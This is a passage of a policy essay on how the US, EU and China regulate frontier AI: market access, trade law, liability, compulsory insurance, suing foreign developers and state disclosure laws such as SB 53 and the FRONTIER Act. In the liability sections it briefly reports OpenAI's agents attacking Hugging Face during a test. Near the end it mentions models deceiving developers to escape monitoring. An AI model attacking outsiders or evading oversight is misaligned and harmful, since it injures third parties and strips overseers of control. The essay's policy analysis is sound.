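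Europe has a large market and strict rules. Its consumers won't leave to avoid those rules, so a company that wants to sell to them has to comply. Enforcement is less certain, because Europe has 125 staff to enforce the rules and hardly any record of doing so yet.

Whether companies can offer separate versions in different markets depends on what the rule requires. A developer trains a large model once and then sells it in many countries. If it tests the model for dangerous abilities or improves the security of its servers to meet European rules, users everywhere benefit, and it would make no sense to train a second, less secure model for Americans. Launch dates, features and filters are much easier to vary by country. A company can exclude European users with a few lines of code, or with a sentence in a licence, as Meta did.

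The Brussels effect is therefore likely to be strongest for safety work during development and weakest for delays and restrictions at release. Where it works, it makes market-access rules more useful for safety but also revives part of the objection. American companies probably have more European revenue to protect than Chinese companies do. If they adopt Europe's standards worldwide while Chinese companies stay out of Europe, the rules mainly slow the American companies. The loss should be small with duties like those in the AI Act. It would be much larger if Europe made market access conditional on pacing, and the Chinese companies least dependent on European sales could refuse.

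Politics could also weaken the effect, because a regulator that expects retaliation may go easier on American companies than the law allows. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026), Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price" after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law.

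### Shutting out Chinese models

Some American politicians would rather keep Chinese models out altogether. Unlike a safety rule, a ban would exclude a Chinese company however carefully it tested its models, and it would do nothing to make American developers more careful.

The China FIREWALL Act, introduced in the House in October 2026, would bar open-weight models developed in China from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, according to MeriTalk. The president went further in July, when he threatened to block American access to Chinese models, as DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reports. Bessent said the government could impose sanctions over the alleged theft of intellectual property, which would at least be a response to what particular companies had done.

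A general ban would address part of the rival-wins objection, since American companies could slow down without losing American customers to Chinese competitors. It wouldn't stop Chinese companies from competing in other countries or improving their models, and it might not cost them much money, because many American users download their models free. Those users would bear some of the cost. The technology specialist Alvin Graylin told DW that for 98 per cent of customers a slightly more knowledgeable model isn't worth paying 10 to 20 times as much.

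A safety rule can, in effect, ban foreign companies. The American AI Security Act, introduced in November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days to review them, with a possible 30-day extension. If the final rules applied to foreign developers, Alibaba would have to show an unreleased model to an American spy agency. It might well stay out of the market instead, and Beijing might forbid it to share the model. Congress could make the rule neutral in practice as well as on paper by accepting tests from an independent body that both governments trusted.

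Trade law also treats safety rules and bans differently. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on services, a government must not favour one member's suppliers over another's. In sectors where it has made commitments, it must also treat foreign suppliers no less favourably than its own. A rule with the same wording for everyone can break the agreement if it gives local firms a competitive advantage, and a rule that treats foreign firms differently can be lawful if it doesn't. The EU requires only foreign companies to appoint a local representative, but it has a good defence because domestic companies are already within its regulators' reach.

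A government can't use safety to justify favouring its own companies. When Antigua challenged American restrictions on internet gambling, the organisation's highest tribunal accepted in 2005 that the United States could restrict gambling to protect public morals, but found that it had not shown that it applied the restrictions equally. One American law appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races. A government that demanded safety tests from DeepSeek and excused a domestic company with a similar model would face the same complaint. The agreement lets a government be stricter with its own companies, so sparing Chinese start-ups, as the kill-switch bill might, is a policy problem but doesn't breach the agreement.

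The FIREWALL Act is fairly safe from a trade challenge because the services agreement's rules on equal treatment don't apply to government purchasing. A general ban on Chinese models would be harder to defend without the exception for national security. In 2019 a panel ruled that it could review a government's use of this exception, but the United States insists that each country judges its own security interests. The appeals tribunal has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses can appeal and leave the case undecided.

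China would be more likely to retaliate than to wait for a ruling. It has already called the American threats "technological bullying", and its draft export controls would let it restrict the technology that foreign companies get from Chinese developers.

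## Liability and compulsory insurance

Under a market-access rule, a regulator decides what a company must do before it sells a model. Liability law leaves that choice to the company but makes it pay afterwards if the model harms someone. In principle, the law treats foreign companies the same way, so an American can sue Moonshot as well as OpenAI. But collecting damages from a foreign company is much harder, which makes the objection that a rival nation would gain more serious for liability than for the safety rules in the EU's AI Act.

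### How liability changes a launch date

Suppose a company has finished a model and can either launch it now or test it for three more months. Launching now would earn an extra $300 million but raise the chance of a serious accident from 1 per cent to 4 per cent. An accident would do $20 billion of harm to outsiders, so the early launch adds $600 million of expected harm (3 per cent of $20 billion) for $300 million in profit. A company that never pays for harm to outsiders will launch anyway. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classes this mismatch between private and public interests as a market failure.

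How far liability corrects this depends on what victims must prove. Under *negligence*, the ordinary rule in American law, a victim must prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Under *strict liability*, the company pays even if it was careful. American courts reserve that rule for a few activities, such as blasting with dynamite, that are dangerous even when done carefully. *Product liability* falls in between. The victim often doesn't have to prove carelessness but must show that the product was defective.

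In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that negligence suits would rarely succeed against a developer that followed standard practice. After a car crash, courts ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, they would ask whether an AI company ran the usual tests, but probably not whether it should have launched the model at all.

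In the example, a negligence case therefore depends on whether the extra three months of testing are standard practice. The figures below are in millions of dollars.

| Rule | Expected damages if it launches early | Expected damages if it tests first | Added damages from launching early | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0 | 0 | 0 | Launches early |
| Negligence, testing is standard | 800 | 0 | 800 | Tests |
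| Negligence, testing is new | 0 | 0 | 0 | Launches early |
| Strict liability | 800 | 200 | 600 | Tests |
| Strict liability, company has only $8 billion | 320 | 80 | 240 | Launches early |

A negligence rule heavily penalizes a company for skipping a well-known precaution but gives it no reason to invent a better one. That is a serious gap in frontier AI, where nobody yet knows which precautions are good enough. Strict liability gives the company a reason to find out. Since the company still expects to pay $200 million after testing a model, it will also drop any that would earn less.

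The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill in the US Senate, takes the product liability approach. It would let victims sue over careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product or a dangerous defect. To prove a design defect, they would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. In the example, the victims would point to the model the company would have had three months later as that alternative. A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risks, goes further and declares the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous.

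The same reasoning applies to a delay of any length. The company keeps testing as long as another month lowers its expected damages by more than it lowers its profit. Weil concludes that liability need not slow AI much if AI's benefits exceed its risks, because developers and their customers would still find it worthwhile to proceed at roughly the same pace. This conclusion holds as long as courts estimate the harm roughly correctly.

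Liability mostly delays releases, since a model that stays inside the laboratory usually harms nobody outside it. The leader loses little research time from such delays, though damages and premiums still take money from the research budget. Liability may slow research more when the research itself endangers outsiders. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any launch. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions and $100 million in computing power for community defences, but OpenAI had not agreed.

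A developer may also pass the cost of liability on to its customers. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, making the developer liable directly raises its safety spending but indirectly lowers it, because higher prices reduce sales. In one case, the developer charges customers more and spends no more on safety than before. Contracts can also shift the cost. OpenAI's standard terms cap what it owes a business customer at that customer's fees from the previous 12 months. The AI LEAD Act would void unreasonable limits of this kind. The cap shouldn't affect claims against OpenAI by outsiders whom the model harms, because they never signed the contract.

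### When a company cannot pay

The company with $8 billion launches early because it can't lose more than it has. An accident that did $200 billion of harm would cost it no more than one that did $20 billion. Lawyers call such a company *judgment-proof*, and any developer could be judgment-proof in a large enough disaster. Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people, for which compensation would bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy. Liability couldn't be enforced at all after human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

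In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes using punitive damages to make AI companies pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. If an AI system caused limited harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe, the company would compensate the victims and also pay for the larger risk it took.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $16 trillion, roughly what COVID-19 is thought to have cost the United States. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, courts could make developers pay the full expected cost by awarding damages of $16 billion for each near miss. If there are only ten, the damages for each would have to be $1.6 trillion, which no company could pay. Weil accepts that his proposal works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI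 Risk*, he also acknowledges that companies might learn to prevent the near misses without doing much about the catastrophes. He would therefore base the damages on how closely the two risks are connected.

American law doesn't allow this. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and have no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than judges to change those rules. Even under a new law, the awards might be unconstitutional, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid. If a near miss did $10 million of actual damage, a $16 billion award would be 1,600 times as large.

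A government could also take a deposit in advance. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a leader and a follower racing to deploy a very powerful AI. A catastrophe would hurt both of them whoever caused it, so the prospect doesn't make the leader any more willing to let the follower go first. A deposit that only the leader would lose does. The leader deploys once the system's value, *V*, reaches

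*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / (*π*(1 − 2*S*)).

Here *I* is the cost of deploying, *π* is the probability that the system is safe, *S* is the follower's share of the value, and *D* is the deposit, which the leader forfeits if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. With *I* = 10, *π* = 0.9 and *S* = 0.3, the leader deploys at a value of 27.8 without a deposit and 55.6, twice as high, with a deposit of 100. If the developer is foreign, a deposit also has the advantage that the money is already in the country.

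### Insurance as a substitute for assets

Compulsory insurance makes a judgment-proof company pay, through its premium, for the risk of damage it could not cover itself. Suppose the law requires the company with $8 billion to insure the remaining $12 billion of damage from a possible accident. Launching early would add $360 million to a fair premium (3 per cent of $12 billion) and $240 million to the company's own expected losses (3 per cent of $8 billion). The total is again $600 million, so the company tests before launching.

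That works only if the insurer finds out whether the company tested. If the premium is the same either way, launching early adds just $240 million, so the company goes ahead. Economists call it *moral hazard* when a company takes less care because somebody else bears the loss.

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, expects insurers to check carefully because their own money is at stake. Fire insurers backed the laboratory that became UL, the American product tester, and car insurers pay for crash-safety ratings. But research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, described by CSIS, found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, rarely enforced strict security requirements, and routinely reimbursed hacked companies for ransoms.

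Trout (2025) tries to explain such differences in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* He argues that insurance reduces harm when an insurer's checks and conditions improve safety by more than the cover weakens the incentive to be careful. For frontier AI, he recommends a narrow requirement to insure against catastrophes. It would encourage one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers it covers, because a single insurer wouldn't have to win business by being lenient. It would also rule out *pure captives*, where a company insures itself through its own subsidiary. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, although it didn't fund the article.

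Insurance also depends on liability. Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance alone probably won't make companies bear the costs they cause. If victims can't win damages, the insurer has little to pay and so little reason to inspect the company.

An insurer can go bankrupt as well, so its premiums won't reflect losses beyond its capital. The United States faced this problem with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each operator buys private insurance, all operators contribute if an accident's damages exceed that coverage, and the government backs them. CSIS describes an industry proposal for an AI version with about $500 million of private coverage per developer and a shared pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. The pool would give each developer a financial reason to care about its competitors'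 safety, which commercial competition otherwise discourages.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) also recommends following the nuclear example by making developers strictly and exclusively liable, but only up to a limit. Weil thinks a limit makes sense for compensating victims but defeats the purpose of deterring catastrophes. CSIS adds that reactors are few and in known locations, whereas a fault in one widely used model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once.

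### What insurers will cover in 2026

Insurers are mostly trying to avoid AI risk. CSIS reports that more than 60 American insurance groups have filed to exclude AI from business policies, and that state regulators have approved over 80 per cent of such requests. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. In July Verisk, which publishes standard policy wording, confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

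Some insurers sell AI cover, but with limits of only $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover. Anthropic agreed to pay five times that amount, $1.5 billion, from its own funds to settle a copyright case. A law that immediately required frontier developers to insure against a $20 billion accident would therefore work much like a ban. Congress could avoid that by starting with a small requirement and raising it as cover became available, or by accepting deposits and a shared pool instead of commercial insurance.

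The exclusions mainly affect companies that use AI, so they may slow adoption more than research. In China, by contrast, four government bodies issued guidelines in March 2026 naming AI as a priority for specialised insurance backed by risk reserves, and a state-controlled insurer already covers some claims over AI-generated content. CSIS therefore sees the American retreat from insuring AI as a disadvantage in the race between countries. That view may be too pessimistic, since insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect a specialised market to develop, as one did for cyber risks. CSIS also received funding for its research from Fathom, a group that promotes one of the remedies CSIS recommends.

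### Suing a developer in China

If an AI agent from a Chinese start-up disabled an American hospital's computers, the hospital would have to go through several stages before receiving any compensation.

An American court can hear a liability claim against a foreign start-up only if it has jurisdiction over the company. Selling subscriptions to Americans would normally be enough to establish jurisdiction, but publishing a file that Americans happen to download might not be.

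Next, it must formally deliver the lawsuit, which lawyers call *service of process*. China doesn't accept service by post from abroad, so the papers usually go through its Ministry of Justice, which can take many months.

If the start-up ignores the case, the court can enter a default judgment against it. If it contests the case, the hospital will need the start-up's test records and logs, but Chinese law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts without official approval.

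Finally, the hospital has to collect. An American court can seize the start-up's American bank accounts and the payments its American customers owe it. For anything else, the hospital must ask a Chinese court to enforce the judgment, which no treaty obliges it to do. Chinese courts have enforced some American judgments since 2017, but they can refuse the part of an award that greatly exceeds the actual loss, which would remove most of the punitive damages in Weil's proposal.

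Getting compensation from a foreign company can take a decade. American homeowners began suing Chinese manufacturers over defective plasterboard in 2009. One of them, Taishan Gypsum, ignored the early cases and then argued that American courts had no power over it. In 2014 a federal judge held it in contempt and barred it from doing business in the United States until it took part in the case. In 2019 Taishan agreed to pay $248 million. The threat to its American business probably helped bring about the settlement, but a foreign developer that gives its AI model away has no American sales to lose.

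Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's court judgments. China and the United States are unlikely to agree on one soon, so most proposals rely on finding someone who can pay and whom a country's own courts can reach.

### Agents, importers and oil tankers

The AI LEAD Act would require a foreign developer to name a permanent resident of the United States as its agent before offering a model there. A plaintiff could then serve a lawsuit on the agent rather than on the developer abroad, which would save months, but the agent wouldn't have to pay the damages. A developer that didn't name an agent could not legally deploy its products in the country, and the Attorney General could seek an injunction.

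Under the bill, if a developer is insolvent or beyond the court's jurisdiction, the deployer can owe whatever the developer would have owed. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system or operates it for others. The deployer can then try to recover the money from the developer. If an American software firm had sold the hospital an agent built on the Chinese model, the hospital could collect from that firm.

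Deployers would therefore have to add this risk to the price of a Chinese model. Suppose an American model costs $1 million a year and a Chinese one $100,000. A firm that expected to pay $500,000 a year in damages it couldn't recover would still choose the Chinese model, but a firm that expected to pay $950,000 would not. The Chinese developer would then have to lower its price or offer a guarantee that American customers trusted. The burden would fall hardest on small businesses, which often can't judge a model's risks and whose insurance may exclude AI.

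The EU has chosen a similar approach for products. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, a victim can claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If neither exists, the victim can claim from a company that stores and ships the product. These rules fit physical goods better than chatbots, because a European who uses a chatbot hosted in China may not be dealing with any importer. The representative that the AI Act requires might also count as an authorised representative under the directive. If so, few people would take the job without a large guarantee from the developer.

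Only individuals can claim under the directive, mainly for injury, damage to private property and lost personal data, so a hospital or Hugging Face couldn't use it. Andrea Bertolini, a law professor quoted by CSIS, says the reform keeps the limitations that made the original 1985 directive largely ineffective. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

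American law gives oil tanker operators a stronger incentive. Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, a tanker's operator must prove before entering an American port that it can pay for a spill, up to a limit set by law. The proof can be an insurance policy or another financial guarantee, and a foreign operator must also name an American agent. Victims can claim directly from the guarantor. The Coast Guard can turn away a ship without a certificate. When the rule took effect in the 1990s, the mutual insurers that cover most of the world's shipping refused to act as guarantors, but specialist companies provided the guarantees instead, and tankers continued to use American ports.

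Congress could apply the same principle to AI by requiring every seller, domestic or foreign, to show that a guarantor with American assets would pay for accidents. The hospital could then collect from the guarantor without going to a Chinese court. A start-up with few assets would pay for its risks through the premium, and the guarantor would have reason to ask how the start-up tested its model.

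App stores, payment companies and cloud providers could refuse sellers without an insurance certificate, although the internet is harder to police than a harbour. Finding guarantors for Chinese developers might be harder, since insurers would want to inspect their laboratories and Beijing might object. Beijing might also suspect that the requirement was a disguised sanction. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude, and Iran's exports fell sharply because almost every major oil port requires cover. A fair system would have to let foreign guarantors qualify if they kept enough money in the United States.

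### Who answers for an open-weight model

When a company runs a model on its own servers, a victim knows whom to sue. With an open-weight model, the developer may be in Hangzhou, an American cloud company may host a copy, a second firm may have retrained it, and the person who used it to do harm may have no money.

Under the AI LEAD Act, the developer isn't strictly liable for harm caused solely by a *substantial modification*, which the bill defines as a deliberate change to the product's purpose or use that the developer didn't authorise and couldn't reasonably have anticipated. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) also treats the developer as the manufacturer unless somebody else alters the model substantially and unforeseeably. But developers publish weights partly so that others can retrain them, and people regularly remove safeguards. A court could reasonably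 find that the developer should have expected both. Courts would have to decide how much retraining makes someone else responsible.

Even if the developer is liable, it may be impossible to collect damages from a Chinese company that earns nothing in America. Under the deployer rule, the defendant in practice would then be the American host or software firm. A criminal who runs the model on his own computer is himself the deployer.

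The EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product is liable for defects in it. The exemption may not protect a developer that publishes model weights to attract customers.

Liability law also doesn't cover the indirect harm from open weights. Weil gives the example of a release that helps other developers catch up, which leads the leading developers to rush out products carelessly. If one of those products hurts someone, the victim can't sue the company that released the weights.

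### Bills in Congress and California's SB 813

The AI LEAD Act had not left committee, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*, and it lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027. One of its two sponsors, Senator Dick Durbin, is retiring, but the other, Josh Hawley, remains. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, and Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would both let people sue over hacking by AI agents. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new Congress to focus on such attacks but calls the scope and timing of any laws uncertain. A Senate draft that Stan (2026) describes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* would create a duty of care for developers.

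California has passed a law that changes liability very little. Under an early version of SB 813, as summarised by BillTrack50, courts would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its model, unless the victim proved otherwise. Weil objected to such protections because they reward a company only for doing what earns the certificate, whereas ordinary liability rewards anything that reduces the risk.

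The version the governor signed on 9 September 2026 contains no such presumption. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), if somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The law doesn't require developers to hire an auditor, and failing to meet a standard doesn't by itself make a company liable. The California State Senate says the law takes effect on 1 January, but the state has until 2028 to work out how to approve auditors.

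### Does liability spare the companies with least to lose?

Dean Ball argues against relying on liability in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He describes an AI agent built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic, which the Chinese start-up Monica AI marketed mainly to Westerners. If the agent had harmed somebody, he writes, Anthropic would have been by far the easiest company to sue, however small its share of the blame. He also worries that judges and juries without technical expertise would set safety standards at a time when "every month matters" in the competition with China.

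The first point is correct under present law. A Chinese developer with no American assets can ignore a judgment that would cost Anthropic billions. CSIS notes that insurers in China face fewer lawsuits, so Chinese developers probably feel less pressure from courts at home too. A company that moved abroad would still be liable for harm to Americans, but it might escape that liability if it also moved its assets and gave up its American sales.

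Exposure to liability depends on more than nationality. Alibaba has an American cloud business that a court could reach, while many American start-ups couldn't pay the damages from a large accident. The AI LEAD Act would also limit each company's share to the harm its own conduct caused. That should help a developer in Anthropic's position if the start-up can pay its part.

Ball's worry about time is weaker, because a later launch doesn't necessarily shorten the American lead in models. But unpredictable verdicts could still reduce research, because a company that can't estimate what it will owe may keep billions in reserve that it would otherwise have spent on it.

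Suppose a Chinese rival has the same choice as the company in the first example, but no assets in America. Under liability alone, the American company tests for three months while the Chinese one launches and takes its customers. If both need a guarantor to sell in the United States, and the guarantor charges for the added risk, launching early costs each $600 million in expected losses and premiums, so both test. The Chinese company can still launch early in countries that don't require a guarantor, or publish its model's weights for Americans to download.

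## Duties to disclose safety practices and incidents

Someone who sues an AI company for carelessness has to find out what precautions it took. Until recently, American companies decided how much to publish about their precautions. Three states now require the largest developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents to officials. These laws don't set safety standards or make companies ask permission to launch a model, so they should do little to reduce a country's lead. It is less clear how much they change what companies do.

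### California, New York and Illinois

California adopted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and New York enacted the RAISE Act on 19 December. According to IAPP's *The new frontier*, the two laws initially differed in their definitions, duties and penalties, but New York amended its law in March 2026 to match California's more closely. Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, thinks the states coordinated the three laws deliberately.

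All three laws deal with catastrophes. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* gives California's threshold for a catastrophe as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. California's law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds the definitions, duties and enforcement nearly identical in all three states. No Chinese model released by October was thought to reach the 10²⁶ threshold, so for now the laws probably bind only American companies.

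A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework explains how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, what precautions it takes and how it protects the model's weights from theft. With each new frontier model, the company also publishes a report summarising its risk assessments.

Other information goes only to officials. In California, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Members of the public can also report incidents to California, as UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* notes.

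Illinois is the only one of the three to require independent audits. Large developers there must also give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns, update them monthly and summarise the reports for directors every quarter, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers only if their work involves catastrophic risks, as Winter and Bullock note in *Radical Optionality* (2026). An engineer on another team who noticed a danger would have to rely on the state's general law, which protects people who report a violation of the law.

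| | California | New York | Illinois | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Yes | Within 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yes | Yearly, with further checks on the largest developers |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff who work on catastrophic risks | None | Yes, with an anonymous channel | None |

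The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the state laws and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A law that prescribed a particular test might be out of date within a year. Companies can update their own procedures at any time, but they can also weaken them. California's law would require a developer that dropped a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did in February, to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days, but would not prevent the change.

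### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a federal bill on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill is based on a much longer draft from June, the Great American AI Act. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that industry, civil-society and labour groups opposed that draft.

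The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as California, but classifies developers by spending as well as revenue. A developer is "large" if over three years it has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. The lower revenue threshold of $50 million covers well-funded laboratories that have few customers and would escape California's heavier duties.

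Large developers would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether they followed their own frameworks. Very large ones would also need a verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their precautions were good enough. The second check is more demanding because a company can follow its framework fully and still take inadequate precautions. The verifier would send its findings to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months.

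The bill also includes a power that, unlike a duty to publish documents, could stop research. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals.

The June draft included whistleblower protection, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the July bill does not.

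### A floor or a ceiling for the states

A federal law can be a *floor*, which lets states require more than it does, or a *ceiling*, which doesn't. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers over safety disclosure, audits and incident reports. The word "new" could exempt existing state laws, or it could mean any duty that goes beyond the federal ones. Either way, the bill would stop states from adding duties later. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the June draft would have blocked a wider range of state laws, but only for three years. The July bill's restriction has no end date.

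Supporters of a ceiling want to spare companies fifty different sets of rules. Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that experience with other digital technologies shows a patchwork of state laws to be costly and self-defeating. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI supports what it calls "reverse federalism", in which Congress would copy the existing state laws into federal law and then override the states.

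So far, a company can write one framework for all three states, meet the shortest reporting deadline and hire an auditor for Illinois, so the frontier laws are hardly a patchwork. Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth* makes a similar point about AI laws in general. Sacks had cited about 1,200 state bills as evidence of chaos, but of 1,136 bills proposed the year before, only 136 became law, and only 26 of those regulated private AI.

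In testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Thierer objects that companies will follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere, so California and New York will set policy for the whole country. That is a fair objection on democratic grounds, but it undercuts the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, because a company that follows the strictest state's rules everywhere has only one standard to meet.

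A ceiling would also make it harder to regulate Chinese models. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its computing threshold but not lower it. If distillation or better software let a Chinese developer build a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the developer would have no duties under the federal law, and no state could add its own disclosure duties. A floor would let states close that gap. Winter and Bullock show how quickly a fixed threshold can become outdated. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost under $6 million.

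Trahan now seems to be moving towards a federal floor. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a *Politico* report that she is rewriting the bill to override only less strict state laws. Her version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes. Democrats will control both houses from January, but *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) stresses that a bill would still have to survive a possible veto.

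The Trump administration could challenge the state laws in court. In December 2025 the president ordered the creation of a task force to do so, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026). The administration may argue that the laws make it harder to compete with China, but that argument depends on how much compliance costs.

### Staff, money and delay

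Under the FRONTIER Act's thresholds, a very large developer spends at least $10 billion on development over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. If it employed 40 people on disclosure at $500,000 each and paid auditors and verifiers $10 million, disclosure would cost $30 million. That is 0.9 per cent of its development spending and 1.8 per cent of its sales at the Act's minimum revenue. The staffing figures are illustrative and do not come from a company or regulator.

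If the company took all that money from its computing budget, it would have 0.9 per cent less computing power. The Institute for Progress calculates that halving computing power causes a delay of 3.25 months, so this reduction would cause a delay of slightly more than a day. Even if the actual expense were ten times larger, the delay would be about two weeks.

Compliance would take a larger share of smaller developers' spending. A developer that just met the definition of "large" would spend about $333 million a year, so a team of eight and a $2 million audit would take 1.8 per cent of that. But these laws impose few duties on developers below that size, and none on an ordinary start-up that builds products on someone else's model.

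The staff time that disclosure takes may matter more than the money it costs. The researchers who understand a model well enough to describe its risks are often the ones the company needs to improve it. A large company can hire more lawyers quickly, but not more of these researchers.

The publication duties cause almost no delay. A company can publish its transparency report on the day it launches the model, and it files incident reports afterwards. The federal auditors and verifiers would work during development and would not have to approve each launch. Keeping the promises in a framework can take longer. If a company has promised three months of testing, the duty to follow the framework makes that testing compulsory.

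The fines may be too small to deter a developer from breaking such a promise. In the liability example, launching three months early was worth $300 million. California can fine a developer at most $1 million for each violation. The FRONTIER Act would allow $1 million for each day a violation continued, or about $90 million over three months, so a developer could still profit from breaking the promise. A court order to stop would be a more serious threat, and the federal bill allows for one.

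### What rivals could learn

If OpenAI published its training methods, such as how it rewards models for good reasoning or which data improved their coding, a Chinese developer could skip months of experiments. But the developer would learn almost nothing about building a better model if OpenAI disclosed that it tests whether each model can help people make biological weapons, and which executive decides whether to launch it.

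Some safety information can be risky to disclose. Details of a model's safeguards could help people get around them, and details of server security could help a thief. A test result can also reveal that a new capability is possible, as OpenAI's release of o1 did for reasoning models. A report published at launch adds little to what competitors can learn by trying the model themselves, but a report about an unreleased model would reveal much more.

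Winter and Bullock therefore want companies to publish what they can without competitive harm and give the sensitive details only to officials. The laws already partly follow this division. California exempts incident reports and the summaries about internal models from its public records law. The FRONTIER Act would let developers remove trade secrets and security details from published documents, provided they explained the omissions and gave the government a complete copy.

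Confidential reports can still leak. Winter and Bullock prefer to send detailed technical information to a federal agency, because they think state governments generally lack the capacity to handle it securely. The FRONTIER Act goes partly against this advice by letting any state attorney general opt in to receive confidential reports about incidents and internal models. If all fifty opted in, spies would have fifty more targets. Congress could reduce that risk by limiting most states to summaries.

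### Little to see so far

Winter and Bullock observe that the state laws essentially require companies to produce documents they were already publishing voluntarily. The main difference is that companies must now by law do what their frameworks promise.

In an early dispute over that duty, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking SB 53 by launching GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework called for when a model posed a high cyber risk. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods. Without a published framework, the Midas Project would have had little to check the launch against. But the dispute gives developers a reason to promise less or write more vaguely.

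There is even less to learn from incident reports. California keeps them confidential, and its first annual summary, which will leave out the companies' names, isn't due until 2027. The state also defines incidents narrowly. A developer that loses control of a model has to report it only if somebody dies or is injured, or if the case falls under another heading, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so California's law may not have required a report. The FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control over a frontier model as an incident.

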